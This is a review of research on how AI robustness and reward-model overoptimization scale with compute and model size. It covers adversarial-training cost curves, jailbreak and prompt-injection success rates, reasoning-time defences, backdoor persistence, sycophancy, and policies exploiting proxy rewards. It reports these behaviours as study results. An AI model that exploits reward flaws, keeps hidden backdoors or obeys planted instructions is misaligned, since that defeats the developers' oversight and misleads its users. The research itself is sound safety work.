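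To compare attack and defence, the researchers measured how fast the attacker's costs rise as the defender spends more. Let D be the compute spent on adversarial training so far, including the search for attacked examples. Let A be the attack compute per input at which 2% of attacks succeed. They calculated A for each saved version of a model as follows:

1. Attack a set of validation examples and record the success rate after every step.
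2. Find the number of steps at which success reaches 2%, interpolating between steps. If it is 1.6% after step 11 and 2.4% after step 12, the answer is 11.5 steps.
3. Convert the steps to FLOPs for a single input.

The slope for one model size is then

s = (change in log A) / (change in log D)

If the slope s is 1, doubling the defence compute forces the attacker to double theirs. If s is 0.5, the attacker needs only 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as much. The slope was below 1 for every model size studied, so attacks succeed more often if both sides double their compute. The defender fared even worse when the attack differed from the one used in training.

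The slope compares how fast attack and defense compute grow, not how much each side uses in total. Defenders use D once, while an attacker uses A for every input, and a little adversarial training can improve robustness a lot. On spam, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

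Larger models also shifted the whole curve in the defender's favor, so attacks required more compute for a given amount of defense. Howe and colleagues argue that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it, even though the slope for each size stays below 1. Their argument extrapolates from classifiers with at most 11.6 billion parameters. Part of the shift is also an automatic result of measuring compute in FLOPs, since each query to a larger model uses more of them.

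### What robustness costs as models grow

A reanalysis of these data puts a number on the defender's side. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines the burden of a safety problem as the effort needed to bring it down to a fixed level, and models that burden as

B(N) = a · N^α

where N is model size. Pretraining compute for Pythia is proportional to N, so with α below 1 the defence takes a shrinking share of the budget, and with α above 1 it takes a growing one.

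Canale registered the analysis before looking at the outcomes. Across eight Pythia sizes up to 2.6 billion parameters, the defence compute needed to push GCG's success rate on the spam task below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the parameter count (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). The largest model was about 340 times the size of the smallest and needed roughly 33 times the defence compute. As a share of pretraining compute, this was a fall from 0.3% to 0.03%. Exponents on three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, though the interval for word length was too wide to support a conclusion.

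This is the best evidence that adversarial robustness takes relatively less compute as models grow, but it has a flaw that Canale acknowledges. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds, against attacks that strengthened slowly, and the largest for only five. That probably inflated the small models' compute use and lowered the exponent. The four smallest models shared a training recipe, but the interval for the exponent on those alone runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be conclusive. When the models trained against random strings instead of GCG, none reached the 10% target, so size did not make up for training on the wrong attack.

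In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute an attacker needs to get a newer chat model to comply with half of a set of harmful requests. The table gives their results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, with compute in trillions of FLOPs and success rates after ten steps.

| Model size | Gradient search: success | Gradient search: compute for 50% | Ready-made templates: success | Ready-made templates: compute for 50% |
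| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 173.7 | 98% | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 399.7 | 94% | 22.8 |

The gradient search took 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, but much of that increase is because the largest model has 14 times the parameters and so needs about 14 times as much compute per query. The search's success rate also fell from 99% to 73%, which does show improved robustness. The largest model was hardly more robust to the templates, which take little compute, and an attacker can choose to use those instead.

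Training mattered more than size in these tests. Among the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models, the gradient search succeeded on all requests against the base model, on 31% after fine-tuning on example conversations, and on 54% after the later training stages. Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B more resistant to an attack in which another language model rewrites the request (success fell from 98% to 75%) but less resistant to the gradient search (success rose from 36% to 67%). Even at a fixed size, therefore, robustness to one attack does not reliably predict robustness to another.

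### More compute at answer time

A developer can also use compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested this with o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, without adversarially training them on the tasks or attacks. In one task, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which an attacker could write anything. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. As the models reasoned for longer, the attack success rate fell towards zero in many of these settings.

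All of those tasks have a clear right answer. On harmful requests, where even human judges often disagree about what counts as a violation, an automated attacker kept succeeding within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's policies, because the attacker often found a harmless-looking version of the request that the policies allowed. Preference judgments are often similarly ambiguous, so the results on arithmetic may not carry over to them.

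Forty human testers found the models harder to break when the models used more reasoning. The testers needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, with no steady trend at the three levels between. Attacks that worked at other levels also worked at the lowest level 36% of the time and at the highest 19% of the time.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They confirmed the benefit when they judged only the final answer. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the lowest limit and about 75% at the highest. Refusal of harmful requests again stayed roughly flat.

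The result reversed when the attacker could read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues then counted a failure whenever forbidden content appeared anywhere in it. For R1-Qwen-14B, robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. The explanation is simple probability. If every token has at least a chance p of being harmful, then over L tokens

P(at least one harmful token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

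If each token independently has a 0.0001 chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad token is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Wu and colleagues caution that a bad line in the reasoning isn't always a practical risk, since many attackers need the model to act on it. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may call outside tools while it reasons.

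Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning reduced the success rate of attacks using altered photographs on a version of o1, but only from 46% to 39%. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed that extra compute helps only if the model can already make sense of attacked inputs, which requires training on similar inputs.

One experiment compared three vision-language models with no, light and heavy adversarial training. Rather than lengthening the models' reasoning, it repeated a defensive instruction in the prompt up to five times and counted the steps an attack needed. When the attack could make large changes to the image, the count rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained model, from 6.7 to 9.2 for the lightly trained one, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the heavily trained one. The lightly trained model gained more when only smaller changes were allowed,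 rising from 18.8 steps to 27.2.

Model size did not substitute for adversarial training. When McDonald and colleagues let models reason step by step about 200 attacked photographs, the accuracy of a 90-billion-parameter Llama model rose only from 27.0% to 27.5%, while two much smaller, adversarially trained models gained about ten points each. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gained five points, about half as much. Its p-value of 0.013 was just above the study's strict cutoff of 0.01, so reasoning may still help some large undefended models.

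For a reward model that reasons before giving its verdict, this suggests that longer reasoning would help most after training on exploitative answers.

### Which safety properties improve with size

Canale also collected published trends for other safety properties. Most come from two to five model sizes within one family, and the trends differ in direction.

| Property | Where larger models do better | Where larger models do worse |
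| --- | --- | --- |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Human testers find larger models harder to break after training on human feedback (2.7 to 52 billion parameters) | Prompts full of bad examples work with fewer examples |
| Resistance to poisoned training data | No finding listed | Larger models are more susceptible (1.5 to 72 billion) |
| Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user's stated view | Visual models rely less on language shortcuts | Larger models agree more |
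| Truthfulness and calibration | Confidence matches accuracy better | The largest models were the least truthful in an early test |
| Deception and backdoors | A good lie detector misses less deception | Backdoors persist most in the largest models |
| Exploitation of rewards | Larger reward models lead to higher gold reward | More capable agents often exploit a faulty reward more |

Canale also lists a study that found no correlation between model size and jailbreak vulnerability within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The two findings about rewards are compatible because one concerns larger reward models and the other concerns stronger agents optimizing against them, so a developer who scales up both gets both effects.

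Canale's second preregistered study directly measured the compute needed to correct faults in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model got the same type of small add-on network, trained on examples until a fault fell below a set rate. With model size N, the compute needed scaled as N^−0.05 for false answers and N^0.48 for risky stated dispositions, such as a wish for power. For sycophancy, the exponent was 0.89, or 0.83 after two extra runs on the largest model, but the interval was too wide to tell whether compute grows in proportion to model size.

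How common a fault was proved a poor predictor of how many examples were needed to fix it. Before correction, agreement with the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but the number of examples needed did not rise with model size overall.

The figure for false answers overstates the larger models' advantage because they started closer to the target. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, from 0.09 when measured in a comparable way. For both false answers and dispositions, the resources needed also grew faster among the larger models, roughly in proportion to model size (N^1) by 72 billion parameters, so the advantage may not continue beyond that size.

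The last test used a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a particular trigger in the prompt. Canale planted a backdoor in each of five chat models of up to 14 billion parameters. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior at every size. When it didn't, the behavior survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models, including the two largest. The backdoor was in a separate frozen component, which may have made it unusually persistent. But the burden in this study includes only the effort of correcting a known fault, not of finding it. With a reward model, the developer usually doesn't know in advance which errors the policy will exploit.

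## Experiments that vary reward model size against a known gold reward

A gold reward lets researchers measure how much damage a reward model's errors do, even without knowing the errors in advance. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, instead of people, as the source of their gold reward. They measured this damage for proxy reward models of many sizes, running a separate optimization against each one.

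### The setup

All the models belong to OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The gold reward model has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, the project in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. The procedure was as follows:

1. Fine-tune a policy with 1.2 billion parameters on answers written by people.
2. Let the policy write two answers to a prompt, score both with the gold model, and label the higher-scoring one as preferred. Repeat this to get 100,000 labelled pairs.
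3. Train proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. Use the other 10% to measure each proxy's validation loss, which is its loss on comparisons it hasn't trained on.
4. Optimize the policy against one proxy at a time, with best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and score the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in many small updates. They left out the KL penalty except in one set of runs. They also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, but excluded them because both barely beat guessing and didn't fit the trend.

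Gao and colleagues shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 therefore means an average improvement of one standard deviation over the starting policy.

The gold score follows a smooth curve only when averaged over many prompts. On a single prompt, it can fall and then rise as the number of samples grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 and best-of-1,000 both picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked a sentence about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

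### Two laws for the gold reward

Let d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. The average gold reward R then follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and may depend on the proxy's size and training data. In both laws, α sets how quickly the gold reward grows and β how strongly further optimization eats into the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to answers unlike those the proxy trained on.

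They wrote the laws in terms of d because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives a theoretical reason to expect a square root. It proves that if the starting policy's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average reward can grow at most in proportion to √KL. Linear growth in d is therefore the fastest that any optimizer could sustain, and the β term describes how the gold reward departs from it.

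The researchers chose the laws empirically, by trying several formulas and keeping the ones that fit best. The reinforcement learning law can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed the slope but made predictions at larger distances substantially worse. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), needs a third constant, and its best fits had a small γ, which makes it nearly the same as the logarithmic form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning law also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

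Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the new results matched the law's prediction. This is better evidence than most fitted curves have, although the new data extended the range of d by only about 30%, from about 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement learning law also extrapolated well from small distances to larger ones, but the researchers had already seen the later data when they chose its form.

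The proxy reward was harder to predict than the gold reward. It appears to grow roughly linearly with d in the long run, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores badly, and fits to the early part of a run systematically underestimated the later proxy scores. A developer who sees only the proxy score can't use the laws to decide when to stop optimizing until someone collects enough gold or human judgments to estimate α and β.

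### How the coefficients change with size

To isolate the effect of reward model size, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. The coefficients changed smoothly across the thousandfold range of proxy sizes, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. Both α and β changed for best-of-n, but one value of α fitted every proxy for reinforcement learning, so all the improvement there came from β.

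For both methods, β is smaller for larger reward models, so the gold reward rises for longer and reaches a higher peak. Gao and colleagues interpret the decrease in β as a smooth improvement in robustness.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, qualitatively reproduced the original results with public models. Their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and their 7-billion-parameter gold model came from AlpacaFarm, an open project for simulating human feedback. Reinforcement learning made slower progress against the largest proxy, so they trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000. Comparing proxies after the same number of steps could make a large reward model look robust only because the policy hadn't yet optimized against it as far. Plotting results against d, as Gao and colleagues did,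 largely avoids this problem.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Both laws determine where the gold reward peaks and how high it gets. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², and setting the derivative to zero gives

α − 2βd = 0, so d* = α/(2β) and R* = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd log d, and the derivative is zero when

α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At that point log d* = α/β − 1, so R* = d*(α − α + β) = βd*. (The original paper labels its plot of predicted best-of-n peak scores with the formula α/2β, but that is the distance at which the peak occurs, not its height.)

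Take α = 1 and compare β = 0.2 with β = 0.1. These values are illustrative and don't come from the experiments.

| Best-of-n law, α = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance at the peak, d* | 2.5 | 5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats | 25 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak, R* | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Answers per prompt needed to get there | about 1,400 | about 200 billion |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 5 | 10 |

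Halving β doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the nats needed to reach it. At d = 2.5, where the gold reward peaks at 1.25 with the first reward model, it is already 1.88 with the second and still rising. But with any positive β, enough optimization brings the gold reward back down to where it started and then below it.

For best-of-n, this may not matter in practice, since nobody will draw 200 billion answers to a prompt. If β is small enough, the peak still exists but is out of reach. The peak is more of a concern in reinforcement learning, which can move much further from the starting policy.

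The reinforcement learning law is also far more sensitive to β. With the same two illustrative values, d* rises from e⁴, about 55, to e⁹, about 8,100, and R* rises from 11 to 810. These results are unrealistic, since no real answer is 810 standard deviations better than average. Real runs have different coefficients and peak much earlier. In OpenAI's summarization work, for instance, quality began to drop at around 10 nats. Under the reinforcement learning law, a peak at 10 nats means α/β is about 2.15. If β were 10% smaller, with the same α, the peak would move to about 16 nats and be 14% higher. A small error in estimating β can therefore produce a large error in the predicted stopping point.

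### Extending the trend to larger reward models

The data don't support extending the trend in β to larger reward models to estimate the size at which overoptimization disappears. Suppose, again only for illustration, that β is 0.2 for a proxy with 3 million parameters and 0.1 for one with 3 billion. If β falls linearly with the logarithm of size, it reaches zero at 3 trillion parameters. If it instead halves with every thousandfold increase in size, it is still 0.05 at 3 trillion and never reaches zero.

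Halfway through the measured range, at about 95 million parameters, the two curves give 0.150 and 0.141, so telling them apart would take very precise measurements. But under the first curve overoptimization ends at a particular size, while under the second every reward model has a peak and increasing its size only moves that peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.05, best-of-n would peak at 100 nats.

The logarithmic trend in β also can't hold for reward models of every size. Past 3 trillion parameters it would make β negative, and the gold reward would then grow faster than in proportion to d. The theoretical √KL limit on that growth rules this out, at least for rewards with normal tails. The trend can still be a good summary of reward models between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also caution that their trends may break down once policies can manipulate a proxy deliberately.

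### The amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, mainly with a 12-million-parameter proxy. For best-of-n, they trained every combination of proxy size and data amount. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but α and β followed a less clean trend with data than with size.

Reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A model that always gives both answers equal odds has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training on more comparisons lowered the loss, but repeating the same ones hardly helped. In a check averaged over reward model sizes, one pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the validation loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many training steps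 as those four passes, brought it to 0.655.

Above the threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster as data were added, but they didn't cross the threshold much earlier. The second finding is a little surprising, since larger pretrained models often learn a new task from fewer examples. Gao and colleagues mention that it contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal results and may be an artifact of their setup.

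A more regular law for data came four years later, from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and their proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold gain that best-of-n reached for any n. With M comparisons, that peak follows

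peak gold gain ≈ a + b·√(log M)

where a and b are fitted constants. For the smallest proxy the fit has an R² of 0.992. Plain log M does almost as well, at 0.990, and the difference isn't statistically significant. For the two larger proxies the square root of the logarithm was significantly better. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted poorly for every proxy.

Either way, the returns diminish sharply. As M goes from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) rises from 2.53 to 3.55. Another gain of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons if the law held that far. Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so collecting comparisons differently might give a different curve. But on this evidence, more data of the same kind raises the peak slowly, and a developer can't count on it to eliminate overoptimization.

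### Does validation loss predict robustness?

Making a reward model larger or training it on more comparisons lowers its validation loss. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how many comparisons they were trained on.

This is the reward model version of accuracy on the line, with validation loss in place of ordinary test accuracy and gold reward after optimization in place of accuracy on the shifted test. If the hypothesis is true, all reward models lie on a single curve, and size only moves a model along it. A larger reward model would then resist exploitation better only to the extent that its validation loss is lower. That would be unlike the classifiers Howe and colleagues attacked, where larger models were not consistently harder to fool without adversarial training.

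To test the idea, Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score at n = 1,000 against validation loss for reward models with different combinations of size and data. They describe the result as weak evidence for the hypothesis, and there are good reasons not to put it more strongly:

- Best-of-1,000 is only about 6 nats of optimization. A robust proxy may not have peaked by then, so the plot partly compares how fast gold scores rise and says little about how they later fall.
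- Larger size and more data lower the loss and raise the gold score, so a general trend in the plot was to be expected. Only the scatter around that trend can show whether size matters separately.
- The validation comparisons come from the starting policy, and best-of-n chooses among that same policy's answers. Reinforcement learning moves further away, and ordinary validation loss may predict less there.

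Later work casts doubt on a general version of the hypothesis. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces, and reward models with similar accuracy led to different policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) also found that accuracy on a fixed set was not enough to tell which judge trained the better policy.

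These results don't refute the original claim, because accuracy and loss are different measures and Raychev and colleagues also changed how they trained their judges. Image classifiers stayed on their line when researchers varied size and the amount of data, but could leave it when the kind of data changed. Similarly, validation loss may predict robustness fairly well among reward models that differ only in size and number of comparisons, but poorly among models built in different ways. The evidence for even this limited claim is one plot at one level of optimization.

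### Policy size and the method of optimization

If reward models grow, policies usually grow too, and a more capable policy might be better at finding the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, first against a proxy with 12 million parameters and then against one with 3 billion. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But it didn't overoptimize more, since both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold score was almost the same.

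The researchers had expected the larger policy's gold reward to peak much earlier, but it did not. After the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the larger policy also had a smaller KL divergence from its starting point than the smaller policy had. One explanation they consider is that a larger policy mainly imitates human demonstrations more accurately, without optimizing harder against the reward model.

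Two policy sizes, only a factor of five apart, can't establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues called this evidence very preliminary in an online post. Raychev and colleagues tried four policy sizes and found that larger policies peaked after fewer training steps when the reward came from a judge that reasons before its verdict. They measured training steps rather than KL divergence, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the claim that policy size hardly matters is one of the weaker ones in the original paper, and a developer scaling both the policy and the reward model shouldn't rely on it.

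How to read all these curves depends on the optimization method. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Both improvement and overoptimization occur at a higher KL divergence in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, and some of the extra divergence may come from changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, such as a harmless shift in style.

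When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold at first, but then reached a higher gold peak. If it were a stronger attack, one might expect it to find worse answers at every level of proxy reward, but it did so only early on. This fits better with both methods drifting toward similar kinds of unfamiliar answers than with reinforcement learning seeking out rare flaws in the proxy. The comparison is indirect, though, and doesn't show what a much longer run would find.

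### The KL penalty as early stopping

In the experiments that varied the KL penalty, the policy and the proxy reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. The penalty had no measurable effect on the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Runs with a higher penalty settled at a smaller KL divergence, but stopping an unpenalized run at that divergence would have given the same gold reward.

At the same KL divergence, however, penalized runs had higher proxy scores, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider. The two kinds of run therefore produced different policies that the gold model rated equally. A commenter on the online post argued that this equivalence should fail for a very good proxy, because if the proxy nearly matched the gold model, a higher proxy score at the same KL divergence would have to bring a higher gold score too. Gao and colleagues replied that penalized runs need many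 more steps to reach the same KL divergence, and guessed that the extra steps might exploit the proxy in some additional way.

They also said that they were less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper, because it was sensitive to training settings. Other sources disagree about what the penalty does:

- A textbook by Nathan Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though it may take more training steps to get there.
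- *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that with a KL penalty the gold reward rose consistently only close to the starting policy. A method that kept the policy to answers resembling the reward model's training data could safely go further.
- For a single proxy trained with 25% of its labels flipped, Coste and colleagues could eliminate overoptimization with a large enough penalty, but at a significant cost in final performance. This is what one would expect if the penalty mostly acts as a brake.

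The second result is the most informative about why the failure occurs. Distance from the starting policy is a crude measure of the risk of overoptimization, since some distant answers still resemble the reward model's training data and some nearby ones don't. If restricting the policy to answers that resemble the training data works better than keeping it close to where it started, then answers unlike that data account for a good part of overoptimization.

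### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

The gold model in the original experiments is itself a neural network from the same family as the proxies, and the largest proxy is half its size. The experiments therefore can't reveal a flaw that the gold model and a proxy share. If both overrate confident nonsense, for example, the policy can learn to write it while the gold reward keeps rising.

The riddle shows that this worry is realistic. The gold model gave the pothole sentence 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", 0.48. Going from best-of-10 to best-of-30,000 raised the gold reward, but most people would say that the answer got worse.

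In the published conference version of their paper, Gao and colleagues state that for this reason the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. A proxy with 3 billion parameters probably shares more of the gold model's errors than one with 3 million does, so its errors are more likely to go uncounted. Some of the fall in β may therefore reflect larger proxies matching the gold model more closely rather than matching human judgments more closely. The size of this effect is unknown, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole trend, which extends down to proxies hundreds of times smaller than the gold model. Still, it makes the results for the largest proxies the least trustworthy, and any extrapolation depends most on those results.

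The 70-billion-parameter gold model that Aouad and colleagues used is a better reference in this respect, because it belongs to a different family from their proxies and is more than 17 times as large as the biggest of them. But they studied how the peak depends on data, so the main evidence on β and size still comes from the older setup.

The original labels also lacked the noise found in practice. They always favored the answer with the higher gold score, even when the two scores were nearly equal, whereas human labelers often disagree. Both later projects tested noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random according to the gold model's confidence, which reversed about a third of them. The square-root-of-log law for data still fitted well, though less closely, so it doesn't seem to depend on perfect labels.

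A larger omission is the difference between what labelers choose and what people want. Labelers can prefer an answer that only looks right, and a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would reward such answers. Synthetic gold models don't capture this difference, because the experiment defines their labels as the truth. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective lies in this mismatch. A larger reward model could have a β close to zero when measured against its labels and still lead a policy toward misleading answers that labelers prefer.

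## Later optimization experiments with direct alignment, ensembles and generative judges

The GPT-3 experiments all used best-of-n or reinforcement learning to optimize against a reward model that gives each answer a numerical score. In later experiments with other designs, larger models still usually resisted overoptimization better, but the trend is less regular and depends on how the reward model was built.

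### Direct alignment

Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on human comparisons without first training a reward model. The best-known one, direct preference optimization (DPO), rearranges the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x

Every policy therefore has an implicit reward, the one for which it would be the best possible policy. The last term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. DPO puts the implicit reward into the usual reward model loss and adjusts the policy to minimize it:

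loss = g(β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − β · log(π(z|x)/π₀(z|x))), with g(t) = −log σ(t)

Here y is again the picked answer and z the rejected one. Two variants change only g. IPO uses (t − 1)² and SLiC uses max(0, 1 − t).

For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tested three direct alignment losses, each with seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak KL penalty (low β) often peaked after a quarter of the training data. A quadratic in √KL, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted these curves about as well as the reinforcement learning law.

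The 1-billion-parameter model had low win rates and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with IPO. Part of this difference arose because the smallest model moved much further from its starting point at the same β. The experiment can't separate the effect of reward model size from that of policy size, since a single network serves as both.

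To measure reliance on length, Rafailov and colleagues regressed log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) on answer length. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the two larger ones, and it explained more at any model size when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. They suggest that models rely on simple features when their capacity is limited or when they can't move far from where they started. Length can't be the whole problem, though, because adding a length correction to the loss did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

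Overoptimization is a little puzzling here, since training uses a fixed set of answers and never samples new ones. The researchers attribute it to the loss, which leaves most answers unconstrained. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the starting policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons between those two. The loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so a policy that assigns the three answers 49%, 49% and 2% has the same loss as one that assigns them 1%, 1% and 98%, even though nobody judged the third answer. In a toy experiment with small recurrent networks, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the training data.

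This favors distribution shift over adversarial search as an explanation, because the damage occurs without a search. But it isn't decisive, because a DPO policy is by construction optimal for its implicit reward. An answer whose implicit reward is too high therefore gains probability even without a search.

The results also suggest that a reward model's validation loss does not determine how robust it is. Among models of the same size, neither the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons nor its loss was discernibly related to the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation across all models, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

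### Generative judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

A generative reward model reads a prompt with two answers and writes which one is better. Raychev and colleagues tested such judges on creative writing, with Qwen3 models in every role:

1. Fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, to predict which story in each pair got more votes. This is the gold judge, and it agrees with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.
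2. Label about 21,800 story pairs with the gold judge, and train judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on them. Answer-only judges learn to write just the verdict. Reasoning judges write out their reasoning first and learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict.
3. Let a policy of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters write two new stories for each prompt. The judge compares them in both orders, and DPO updates the policy on the result. Repeat this for about 460 steps.
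4. Have the gold judge compare stories from different runs and stages of training, and turn its verdicts into Elo ratings.

The researchers fitted the average Elo rating of each run's five best checkpoints to the logarithms of judge size and policy size. Each doubling of judge size added 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. A lead of D points means a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so the policy with the larger judge would win about 69% or 66% of comparisons, respectively, against one whose judge was half the size. Doubling the policy's size added 176 points with answer-only judges and 119 with reasoning judges.

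A policy can benefit from training with a judge larger than itself. With answer-only judges, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 under a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 under an 8-billion one and 1,719 under a 14-billion one. The trend was less regular with reasoning judges, where the same policy peaked at 1,507 under the 8-billion-parameter judge but 1,451 under the 14-billion one. This 56-point drop is about the size of the fit's typical error, so it may be noise.

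The fitted gain of 136 points per doubling should not be extrapolated far beyond 14 billion parameters. Between the 4-billion and 14-billion answer-only judges, the five-checkpoint average rose from 1,467 to 1,630, or only about 90 points per doubling. The fit also estimates six coefficients from just 16 combinations of policy and judge.

Overoptimization was clearest with reasoning judges. In one comparison where the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while the training judge's rating of it kept rising. Across the eight matched settings, policies lost an average of 130 points from their peak to the end of training with reasoning judges, and 60 with answer-only judges.

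Larger policies also peaked earlier under reasoning judges. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best at the end of training. Under an answer-only judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy didn't peak until step 450. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect of policy size in reinforcement learning against conventional reward models.

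A larger policy can also gain less from a given reward model. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports that the average improvement from training against a 32-billion-parameter reward model fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. The larger policies may have exploited the reward model more, or they may just have been good already and had less room to improve.

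### How far to trust the judge-size trend

The gold judge comes from the same model family as the other judges and provided all their training labels, so it could share their errors, as in the GPT-3 experiments. The researchers also used the gold judge to pick the best checkpoints, apparently ran each combination only once, and tested the trained judges only on creative writing.

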